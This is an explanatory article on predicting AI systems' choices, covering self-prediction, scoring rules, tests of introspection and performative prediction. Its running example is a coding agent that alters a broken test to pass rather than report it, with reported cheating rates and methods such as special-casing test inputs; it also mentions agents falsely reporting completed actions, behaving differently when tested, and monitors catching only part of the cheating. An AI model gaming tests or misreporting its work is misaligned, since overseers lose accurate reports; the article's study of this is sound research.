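# Predicting what AI systems will choose: self-prediction compared with prediction by developers, evaluators and other outside judges

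## What counts as predicting an AI system's choice

Predicting an AI system's choice means stating in advance what the system will do in a given situation. Developers make such predictions when they decide whether a product is ready for release. Outside testers also make them, and other AI systems can too. The system can also predict its own choices, since a program that answers questions in English will answer questions about its own behavior.

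A "choice" here is any output the system produces when it could have produced a different one, from a letter in a multiple-choice test to the deletion of a file. The word does not imply deliberation or free will. The *target model* is the system whose choices are being predicted. Its *actual behaviour* is what it does when someone runs it on the situation, and a prediction is right if it matches that behaviour.

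### Models, sampling, fine-tuning and agents

Nearly all the systems in this field of research are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. The probability of a whole answer is then a product, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write as

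P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To produce an answer, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the function again on the longer text, and repeats. This random drawing, or *sampling*, is why the same question can bring different answers on different occasions.

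A setting called temperature controls how much randomness is allowed in drawing each token. Answers to the same prompt often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way computers add numbers. They round off as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. A user's answer can therefore change with the amount of traffic from other users.

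Developers first train a model on text, often trillions of tokens of it, adjusting its internal parameters (its weights) until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Companies fine-tune models to follow instructions and use tools. Researchers also fine-tune models to predict a target's behaviour, using descriptions of situations paired with what the target did in them. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour slightly changed that behaviour, so they compared its predictions with its behaviour after the training.

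A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to a harness, a program that passes the model's outputs to tools such as a file editor or a browser, feeds the results back as new text, and repeats this until the task is done. Because an agent changes things outside the conversation, its own account of what happened may be wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. An agent's actual behaviour therefore has to include the resulting state of whatever it acts on, such as the database in this example.

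Predicting what an agent will do also means predicting the outcome of many steps, over which small random differences can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents attempt 500 software repairs ten times in each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs with about 31 tool calls each. Within a configuration, the success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst rounds, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies.

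### The broken test

In the example used throughout, a developer asks a coding agent to write a function and gives it a set of automatic tests that the function must pass. One test is wrong because it requires a result that contradicts the function's written description, so no function that follows the description can pass every test. The agent can report the fault and stop, or alter the test and submit work that appears to succeed.

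In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built hundreds of situations of this kind by corrupting the tests in existing collections of programming tasks. In one task, the function must count the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the corrupted test passes only if the function returns three. The researchers told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed the corrupted test in 76% of the tasks that came from real software projects, but in only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles.

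Those figures describe models of 2025, and newer ones may well differ. The rates also moved a lot when small things changed, which matters more for prediction. On puzzles with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. On the harder software tasks, giving the agent an explicit way to call in a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. "Altering the test" also covered several acts. Some agents edited the test file against orders. Others left the file alone and wrote either an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or code that recognises the test's input and returns the required answer for that input only.

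### Four things one can predict

M(s) denotes what model M does in situation s. The most literal kind of prediction is of the *single choice* M(s), such as which file an agent will edit and what it will write there. When the output is longer than a few words, such a prediction is almost sure to fail and is seldom needed.

More often the prediction concerns a *property of the choice*, f(M(s)). For example, f might be 1 if the agent tampers with the test and 0 if it doesn't. Binder and colleagues asked models whether their answer to a given question would favour the short-term or the long-term option, whether it would be an even number, or what its second character would be. They asked about properties because a model asked for its whole answer can ignore the words "what would you say if" and just answer the question without predicting anything. To give a property of its answer, the model has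 to take the further step of working out that property.

Because sampling makes behaviour vary, a third object of prediction is the *probability of the choice over repeated runs*, p(s) = Pr[f(M(s)) = 1]. In an illustration from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect prediction of the second letter of its answer gives "a" a probability of 70%. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) studies a probability of this kind called rerun consistency, the chance that a fresh run on the same question reproduces the first run's answer. The paper estimates it by running the target ten times per question, which gives only a rough figure.

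This probability limits how accurate yes-or-no predictions can be. If an agent alters a certain broken test in 60% of runs, even a predictor with perfect knowledge of the agent will be wrong 40% of the time if it has to name one outcome.

The fourth object is the *rate of a behaviour over many users*, which is the average of p(s) over the situations users bring, weighted by how often each comes up. Predicting it requires knowing something about the users as well as the model. For example, the share of coding sessions in which a company's new agent will tamper with a test depends partly on how many of the company's customers have broken tests.

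An average rate can be a poor guide to any one situation. One of the agents in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of its tasks on average. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of tasks in all five attempts (0.344⁵) and about 88% in at least one (1 − 0.656⁵). The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. So the agent's chance of success must have varied a great deal between tasks, with some solved almost always and others almost never. There is no reason to expect the rate of tampering to be more uniform across broken tests, so a developer who forecasts the overall rate accurately may still be unable to predict what will happen in a particular customer's project.

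### Who predicts, and from what

In *self-prediction*, the target model states what it would do in a described situation without first doing it. Any other person or system that predicts the target's choice is an *outside predictor*. *Cross-prediction* is prediction by a different language model, usually one that researchers have trained on examples of the target's behaviour. These predictors have different information, and for the broken test they would face different questions.

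| Predictor | What it usually has | Question about the broken test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (target model) | The description of the situation, and whatever its own weights make available | If one of the tests contradicted the specification, would you report it or alter it? |
| Another language model | The description, examples of the agent's past behaviour, sometimes its reasoning text | Given these records, how likely is this agent to alter this test? |
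| The developer | All of the above, plus training data, internal activations and records of customers' use | In what share of sessions will the new agent alter a test after release? |
| An outside evaluator or user | Inputs and outputs, and as much else as the developer discloses | Is it safe to leave this agent alone with our code? |
| A statistical method | Numbers only: past frequencies, or measurements of activations | What probability does the formula give for this case? |

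*Reasoning text* is the working that many current models write out before their final answer. It looks like an explanation of the answer but may not be one. Levy and colleagues cite a series of experiments in which hints planted in a question changed a model's answer but did not appear in its written reasoning. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output, and only someone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. Outsiders can't get most training data because companies seldom publish it, and there is far too much of it for even a developer to read.

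The target often has less documented information about itself than its developer has. It cannot look up the data it was trained on, and nobody gives it a list of the activations that produce its answers. It also has no record of what it did in earlier sessions unless someone pastes the transcripts into the conversation. Only experiments can settle whether the target has something else that makes up for this.

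Prediction also differs from detection, in which a monitor reads a finished run and judges whether the agent cheated. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, monitoring models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles and 42–65% on the software projects. Levy and colleagues' model also reads a finished run, but it counts as a predictor here because its task is to predict what *another* run would do. It is a hybrid predictor, since its training starts from a copy of the target's own weights.

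### Why not simply run the model?

Binder and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. To learn whether a model would give an even number, a researcher can ask it the question and check the answer. A developer can likewise learn how a model responds to a broken test by giving it one, as *ImpossibleBench* does.

Often, though, running the model to find out what it will choose is unwise or impossible. Giving an agent access to a hospital's records to see whether it will delete them puts the records at risk. If an agent does something harmful once in a million sessions, ten thousand test sessions will almost certainly miss it, while a hundred million sessions with customers will contain about a hundred cases. Even for harmless questions, Levy and colleagues point out that checking an answer by rerunning the model N times multiplies an already expensive computation by N, which rules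 it out for a service that must decide on the spot whether to pass each answer to a human. A model may also recognise an artificial situation as a test and behave differently than it would with a real customer. Sometimes the model doesn't exist yet because the developer is still deciding whether to train it.

Even when a developer can test a model, someone still has to predict what it will do in situations the test didn't cover. Anyone who had tested GPT-5 only under strict instructions, where it cheated on 1% of the puzzles, would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat for a customer who wrote looser instructions.

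### The central comparison

Suppose the agent says it would report the broken test, and then does. Its prediction was correct, but this is weak evidence that it has any special knowledge of itself, because any model trained on enough text about AI assistants could have guessed that a well-made assistant reports faulty tests. Better evidence would be that the agent predicts its own choices more accurately than an outside predictor with the same information.

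Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to a fact about oneself that a model can report correctly but a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, cannot. A model's correct report of its own name does not count, because the name was probably in its training data or its instructions. A correct report that it is bad at three-digit multiplication might count, unless its training included many corrections from which another model could conclude the same thing.

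The researchers cannot give the outsider all of a commercial model's training data, so they fine-tune the target and the outsider on the same number of examples of the target's behaviour. They then ask both to predict what the target will do in situations neither has seen. For the broken test, they would give the agent and a second model the same few thousand records of how the agent has handled faulty tests, then ask both about a new one. If the agent consistently predicted its own choices better, that would suggest *privileged access*, information about itself that an equally informed outsider cannot get. The second model might instead be worse at the task in general, so the researchers also swap the roles and check whether each model is the better predictor when it is the target. The design assumes, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, that examples of behaviour are about as useful to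 the outsider as the full training data would be.

If the second model predicts as well as the agent or better, the agent's statements about itself add nothing beyond what its records supply, which would be a finding about self-knowledge. A developer who only wants the best forecast has less reason to keep the information equal, and can give the second model reasoning text, activations and customer records that the agent never receives. The agent could therefore predict better when both have the same information and still be the worse source in practice.

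## How predictive accuracy is scored

### Accuracy and the most-common-answer baseline

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the target's actual behaviour. On its own it means little, because some targets are much easier to predict than others. Suppose a target model picks option A on 80% of prompts. Anyone can score 80% by guessing A every time, without reading a single prompt. That score is the *most-common-answer baseline*. A predictor with 85% accuracy beats it by five points out of a possible twenty:

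(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25

The predictor has closed a quarter of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as a failure if it doesn't beat this baseline.

On a short test, that quarter may be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error around a score of 85% is about seven points, so the predictor may be no better than the baseline. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is about 1.6 points.

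Fine-tuning a model to predict itself may also raise the baseline, by making the model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. If the baseline rises from 50% to 70% during training while self-prediction accuracy rises from 55% to 72%, accuracy has gone up by 17 points, but the model now closes only about 7% of the gap between the baseline and 100%, down from 10%. To rule out gains from more uniform answers, Binder and colleagues resampled their test prompts so that the model's answers were equally varied before and after training.

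Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. Before training, the models in that experiment refused about half of the questions about their hypothetical behaviour. The researchers counted each refusal as a wrong prediction, since otherwise a model could raise its score by declining the hard questions. An untrained model's low score may therefore partly reflect unwillingness to predict. The researchers also excluded prompts when the model being predicted had refused to answer the prompt itself.

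### The ceiling set by randomness

The formula above treats 100% accuracy as attainable, but it usually isn't when the target's answers vary from run to run. If the target picks A with probability 0.7 on every prompt, the best strategy is to predict A every time, which is right 70% of the time on average. A predictor that imitates the target by saying "A" on a random 70% of prompts is right only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). In general, the highest expected accuracy is the probability of the target's most likely answer to each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

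The baseline here is also 70%, so even a skilled predictor can't be expected to beat it. If a target instead picks A with probability 0.9 on half the prompts and B with probability 0.9 on the other half, the baseline is 50% and the ceiling is 90%. A predictor with 80% accuracy then closes (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 75% of the gap between baseline and ceiling, compared with 60% under the first formula.

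Researchers must run each prompt repeatedly to estimate the accuracy ceiling, and too few runs make the target look more predictable than it is. If a target chooses between A and B with equal probability and researchers run each prompt only twice, the two answers will agree half the time by chance. Those prompts will look 100% predictable and the rest 50%, so the estimated ceiling will average 75% when the true ceiling is 50%. Binder and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their main accuracy tests by running the target at temperature 0.

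### Scores for probabilities

A predictor can also give a probability instead of naming one outcome. Its forecasts are well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose broken tests come in two equally common kinds, and a coding agent alters the first kind in 90% of runs and the second in 10%. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because the agent alters half of all the tests, but these forecasts don't show which tests it is more likely to alter.

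Two standard scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − oᵢ)²

where qᵢ is the predicted probability in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score, which Gneiting credits to a 1952 paper by Good, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

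logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A lower score is better for both formulas as written here. Some authors reverse the sign so that a higher score is better, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes both conventions.

The table gives four forecasters' expected scores for the two kinds of broken test. For the accuracy column, each forecaster names the outcome it considers more likely. The last column measures calibration, as explained below.

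| Forecast for the first and second kind | Accuracy | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 40 points |
| 60% and 40% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 30 points |
| 90% and 10% (the true rates) | 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0 points |
| 100% and 0% | 90% | 0.10 | infinite | 10 points |

The last three forecasters have the same accuracy, but only one has the probabilities right. That one does best on both the Brier and logarithmic scores because these scores are *proper*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

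The algebra is short for the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of q has an expected score of

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from the target's own randomness, and no forecaster can remove it. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained to minimise that distance would learn to claim certainty when the chance is really 70%.

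The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, which matters for rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a harmful act a probability of 1 in 100, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and the act occurs. Their Brier scores are almost identical (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

When researchers can run the target many times on each prompt, they can compare a forecast with the target's actual distribution of answers instead of a single outcome. Binder and colleagues measure the gap with the *mean absolute deviation*. They sample both the target's answers and its predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1, and calculate how often each property (such as "a" as the second letter) occurs in the answers and in the predictions. They sort the properties into bins by how often they occur in the actual answers, find the absolute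 difference between the average actual and average predicted probability in each bin, and average these differences over the bins. If the actual averages in three bins are 10%, 40% and 80% and the predicted ones are 20%, 35% and 65%, the deviation is (10 + 5 + 15) / 3 = 10 percentage points.

This differs from ordinary calibration, which groups cases by the forecast. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated in the ordinary sense but has a deviation of 40 points in the table. Binning can also hide errors, because those within a bin can cancel out. If a model predicts 30% for one prompt and 90% for another, and the true figure is 60% for both, the deviation is zero.

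### Scores for rates and rare behaviours

Predictions are often about rates, meaning how often a model does something in each of several kinds of situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, for example, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when a user pushes back. They scored predictions of these rates by their correlation with the measured rates, by the average size of the error, and by the average error with its sign kept, which they call signed bias.

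Correlation, average error and signed bias can disagree. Suppose a model gives in to pushback in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases in four subjects, and predicts 0%, 5%, 10% and 15%. The correlation is 1 because the predictions rise in step with the measured rates. But the model badly understates the behaviour, with an average error of 17.5 points and a signed bias of −17.5 points. If it predicted 0% in every subject, the correlation would be undefined, and Blandfort and Pawar score such a prediction as zero.

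Measured rates are noisy because they come from a limited number of runs, so even a predictor that knew the true rates would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones. The correlation it would reach is called the *noise ceiling*. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this ceiling by simulation, redrawing the measurements many times to see how much they vary by chance. A correlation of 0.3 is half the ceiling if the ceiling is 0.6, but a third if it is 0.9.

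Rates near zero need different measures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in various ways, with many of the rates below 100 per 100,000 responses. If a developer forecasts 2 cases per 100,000 and 40 occur, the error is only 0.038 percentage points, but there are twenty times as many cases as expected. The researchers therefore report the *symmetric multiplicative error*:

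max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted and the actual rate. It is 20 in this example, and would also be 20 if the developer had forecast 40 and seen 2.

The ratio breaks down when one of the rates is zero, which happens easily: a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues keep the ratio finite by replacing the raw rate K/N, for K cases in N responses, with

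(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This method, called Jeffreys smoothing, adds half a case and half a non-case to the data. If a developer finds no cases in 100,000 test responses and four in 100,000 responses after release, the smoothed rates are about 0.5 and 4.5 per 100,000, so the prediction is off by a factor of nine.

But the result depends on the size of the test. If there are no cases in only 10,000 test responses, the smoothed forecast is about 5 per 100,000, and the error falls to about 1.1×. The smaller test gives a better score despite providing less evidence, so a low error on a behaviour that nobody saw in testing deserves little credit.

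For their formal comparisons between forecasting methods, Williams and colleagues use the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, which is the logarithmic score applied to counts. If a forecast gives each response a probability p of misbehaviour, and K of N responses misbehave, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

and lower is better. Suppose 20 of 100,000 responses misbehave. A forecast of exactly 20 per 100,000 scores 190.3, a forecast of 10 scores 194.2 and a forecast of 40 scores 196.5. Guessing twice the true rate therefore costs somewhat more than guessing half of it, whereas the symmetric multiplicative error is 2× for both. A forecast of zero would have an infinite score as soon as one case occurred, so here too the forecasts need smoothing.

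The two measures also weight behaviours differently, so they can rank the same methods differently. With 200 cases instead of 20, an estimate wrong by a factor of two would lower the log-likelihood about ten times as much. The average log-likelihood over many kinds of misbehaviour therefore mostly reflects the common kinds, while an average of multiplicative errors counts rare and common kinds equally.

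Forecasts of rates also need a baseline. Williams and colleagues assume that nothing will change and use the previous model's rate. This baseline is hard to beat when successive models behave alike, but it cannot show which behaviours are about to become more common.

None of these scores covers kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to forecast. For these, the researchers calculate the lowest rate at which their search would almost certainly have found a new kind. They assume that the search catches any new kind that appears at least ten times. In about 700,000 responses, a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times, and the chance that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. If the assumption holds, finding nothing is good evidence against new behaviours at or above that rate, but much weaker evidence against rarer ones.

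### How much an explanation helps

Some experiments test whether a model's explanation of one choice helps an outsider to predict its next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a target model decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. A second model sees the case and the answer, and predicts what the target will conclude about another patient who differs in one or two respects. This second case is a *counterfactual input*. The predictor makes its forecast once without the explanation and once with it, and the *normalized simulatability gain* is

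(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20. The explanation has removed a fifth of the predictor's errors, which fall from 30 per hundred cases to 24. A gain of 1 means the explanation made the predictions perfect, and a gain of 0 means it didn't help. A negative gain means it made the predictions less accurate. If accuracy had dropped to 0.67, the gain would be −0.10.

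The measure becomes unstable when the target is already easy to predict. Starting from an accuracy of 0.97, one extra percentage point gives a gain of 0.33, and one lost point gives −0.33. Because the measure is calculated relative to perfect accuracy, it also understates how useful explanations are when the target's behavior is partly random. If that randomness limited accuracy to 0.90, a rise from 0.70 to 0.76 would be 30% of the possible improvement, but the measure would give 20%.

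The result also depends on the choice of second case. If it is too similar to the first, it hardly tests the explanation, and if it is too different, predicting the answer takes knowledge that the explanation couldn't have supplied. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an outsider has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Randomly edited cases may describe patients who could not exist, so the researchers took their second cases from the same real datasets as the first.

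### What makes a comparison of self and outsider fair

Before researchers credit a model with privileged access, they have to rule out more ordinary reasons why it might predict its own choices better than an outsider does.

The agent and the outside predictor need equal information. If the agent can read the broken test while the outsider gets only a one-line summary, the agent may predict better for that reason alone. Even when both have the same information, the answer may be obvious from the question. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers trained on the words of the input, with no access to the model's later processing, did about as well as the models. Without that control, a model's understanding of the question could be mistaken for introspection.

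Blandfort and Pawar ask each question a second time about "capable AI agents in general" to check whether a model's statements merely reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. They also give another model a record of the first model's past behaviour and have it make the forecast.

Both models need the same number of training examples because an outsider that has seen fewer of the target's choices may predict less accurately for that reason alone. Binder and colleagues give both models the same examples. They also test whether the outsider would catch up with more, and find that one outsider stopped improving after about 10,000. They collect the examples from the target after its own fine-tuning, since otherwise the outsider would learn to predict how the target behaved before it.

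Testing each pair of models in both directions guards against mistaking general ability for self-knowledge. Suppose model A predicts its own choices with 50% accuracy and model B predicts A's with 35%. If B predicts its own choices with 50% accuracy and A predicts B's with only 37%, one model's superior ability can't explain both results. If A instead predicts B's choices better than B does, A's superior ability probably explains both. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a two-way test of this kind between two small models. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that the general ability of the model giving the explanation mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

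Even a self-advantage in both directions can have an ordinary cause. A model that answers every question about others by reporting its own preferences will do well on targets that resemble it, and best on itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, control for this similarity. They ask a model which of two sentences is grammatical, and compare its replies with the probabilities that it and other models assign to the same sentences. They measure similarity by family relationship and by how closely the models' sentence probabilities correlate. The 21 models include some that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

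Suppose model A's replies correlate at 0.30 with the behaviour of a model whose similarity to A is 0.2, and at 0.65 with that of a model whose similarity is 0.9. A straight line through these points reaches 0.70 at a similarity of 1, which is A's similarity to itself. If A's replies correlate with its own behaviour at 0.70, similarity explains the whole advantage. A higher correlation, such as 0.85, would suggest privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu use a regression to estimate this extra "same model" effect in real data.

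Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If a model's replies and its probabilities each favour the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, the two will agree on 82% of pairs even if they are otherwise unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so an observed agreement of 86% gives a kappa of (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22.

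A negative result is also less informative when models behave alike, because each model then has little to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to the target as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between the target's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, that share is about 56%. This is an upper limit on possible self-knowledge, because some of the target-specific variation may be something no model could report.

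The model and the outside predictor should also use similar amounts of computation. Otherwise, a model could appear to introspect when it is using a method open to anyone. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that another person used on them, and correctly reports a fever. Nobody would call that introspection, and the same applies to a model that judges from the style of a sentence it wrote whether its temperature setting is high, since any other reader could make the same judgement. Song and Lederman's group therefore counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with equal or less computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this definition to an earlier one that required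 only a causal link between the internal state and the report. For the same reason, it is unfair to compare a model that must answer at once with an outsider that may run the model ten times before answering.

Researchers should freeze the predictions before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise they can try many methods and report the one that happened to work. If 20 predictors guess at random on 100 two-way choices, the best of them will typically score about 59%, which looks like modest skill. Blandfort and Pawar choose their prompts and settings using one part of the data, then run the final test once on a part they had set aside.

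Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved their method after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they found two errors in the registered baselines, both of which had favoured their method. One was a copying mistake that put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They corrected both errors and published the earlier results next to the corrected ones. They no longer present the corrected results as a confirmatory test, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections.

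## When making or announcing a prediction changes the choice

A forecast can change the outcome, and the scores described so far don't account for this. For example, if a developer announces that a new coding agent will alter broken tests in half of all sessions, customers may tighten their instructions, and the rate will then fall below the forecast. This differs from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a hidden prediction is correlated with a choice but doesn't influence it.

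### The contrarian chooser

An agent that can either report a broken test or alter it could be programmed in a few lines of code to read any prediction about itself and do the opposite. No prediction shown to this agent can come true, but observers could still predict its choice if they kept the prediction hidden from it. The literature on self-prediction has long discussed this problem. *Self prediction*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests keeping the prediction from the agent by having the predictor work from a dungeon or a distant planet.

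Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a hidden prediction can still change the choice, because the chooser may be able to work it out. His chooser knows everything the predictor knows, can calculate what follows from it before it must choose, and cares more about escaping prediction than about which option it gets. Suppose reporting is worth 10 to the chooser, altering the test is worth 6, and doing something unpredicted adds 5. If the predictor expects a report, altering the test is worth 11 and reporting is worth 10, so the chooser alters the test.

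If the predictor's information correctly implied that the chooser would report, the chooser would draw the same conclusion from it and alter the test instead. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven thought this applied to computers as much as to people, and concluded that a system can obey exact physical laws and still be unpredictable in principle.

Working out an answer and then reversing it doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can duplicate the reversal. An onlooker might predict that the chooser will do something other than what the predictor expects. Scriven accepts this, but points out that with a hundred options such a prediction rules out only one. A chooser can also defeat several predictors at once, as long as it has more options than there are predictors.

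Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument relies on an unstated premise that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough time to finish calculating. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's own calculation. The chooser has to duplicate the predictor's calculation and then act against it. If each needs at least one more step than the other uses, they can't both finish.

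Suppose the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the chooser only 500. The chooser runs out of time and falls back on some default, which the predictor can foresee. If the chooser can also do 1,000 steps, it avoids being predicted, but only because this predictor was too slow. So for every predictor there may be a chooser that defeats it, but it doesn't follow that a single chooser defeats every predictor, which is what Scriven's argument needed. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, since the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might run forever.

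Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to think both calculations can finish, and that Scriven's strange conclusion is a reason to doubt that they can, but they don't prove that the two always conflict. Their objection also doesn't apply when the prediction is announced, because a chooser that hears the prediction doesn't need to calculate it. A developer with more computing power than its agent can therefore avoid the problem Scriven describes, provided it doesn't tell the agent its prediction.

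### Announcements that come true

Most audiences are less determined to defy predictions than Scriven's chooser. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, asked whether a public forecast could allow for its own effect and still come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the result shared by the 1954 papers using a *response function* f, where f(p) is the probability of the event after someone announces probability p. The announced probability is correct if f(p) = p, and such a p is called a *fixed point*.

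If f is continuous, it must have a fixed point. Because f(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer announces that its agent will alter broken tests in a share p of sessions, and customers react so that the actual share is

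f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the developer announces a rate of p, customers' reactions make the actual rate 0.9 − 0.6p. Announcing 0% leads to a rate of 90%, and announcing 90% leads to a rate of 36%. The announced and actual rates match when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, or 56.25%.

The developer can find this figure without knowing the formula by repeatedly announcing the rate it last observed. If it starts at 90%, the next announcements are 36%, 68.4%, 49.0% and 60.6%, each 0.6 times as far from the fixed point as the one before. With a steeper response, such as f(p) = 1 − p, the announcements would alternate between 90% and 10% indefinitely, even though an announcement of 50% would be correct.

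A strict contrarian has no fixed point. Suppose the agent alters the test whenever the announced probability of altering, p, is below 50%, and reports it otherwise. Then the actual probability of altering, f(p), is 1 when p is below 50% and 0 when p is 50% or higher, so it jumps at 50% and never equals p. If the agent instead flips a fair coin when it hears exactly 50%, that announcement is correct. Scriven used this kind of jump to object to Simon, arguing that real elections can have one at 50%, where a forecast switches from one winner to the other.

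The forecaster can randomise even if the agent doesn't. Suppose it announces a 49.9% chance that the contrarian will alter the test half the time, and a 50.1% chance the other half. The contrarian alters the test after the lower figure and reports it after the higher one, so it alters the test 50% of the time, which matches the average forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can learn such randomised predictions from observed outcomes, however abruptly the audience's reaction changes with the prediction, and that the predictions pass a wide range of calibration tests.

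Forecasts can pass those tests and still be uninformative. Anyone who knows the contrarian's rule could work out the outcome with certainty from the announcement, yet the announced figures are never far from 50%. In one of Perdomo's examples, the calibrated forecasts have an average squared error of about 0.25, while announcing 0% or 100% would have given an error of only 0.01, because the audience then behaves much more predictably.

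### What a scored forecaster will announce

Perdomo and three co-authors brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. In their framework the source depends on the model in use: D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. This gives two meanings of a good model, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain:

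- A *performatively stable* model θₛ has the lowest average error on the data that it brings about, so it minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over θ.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that the candidate itself would bring about, so it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

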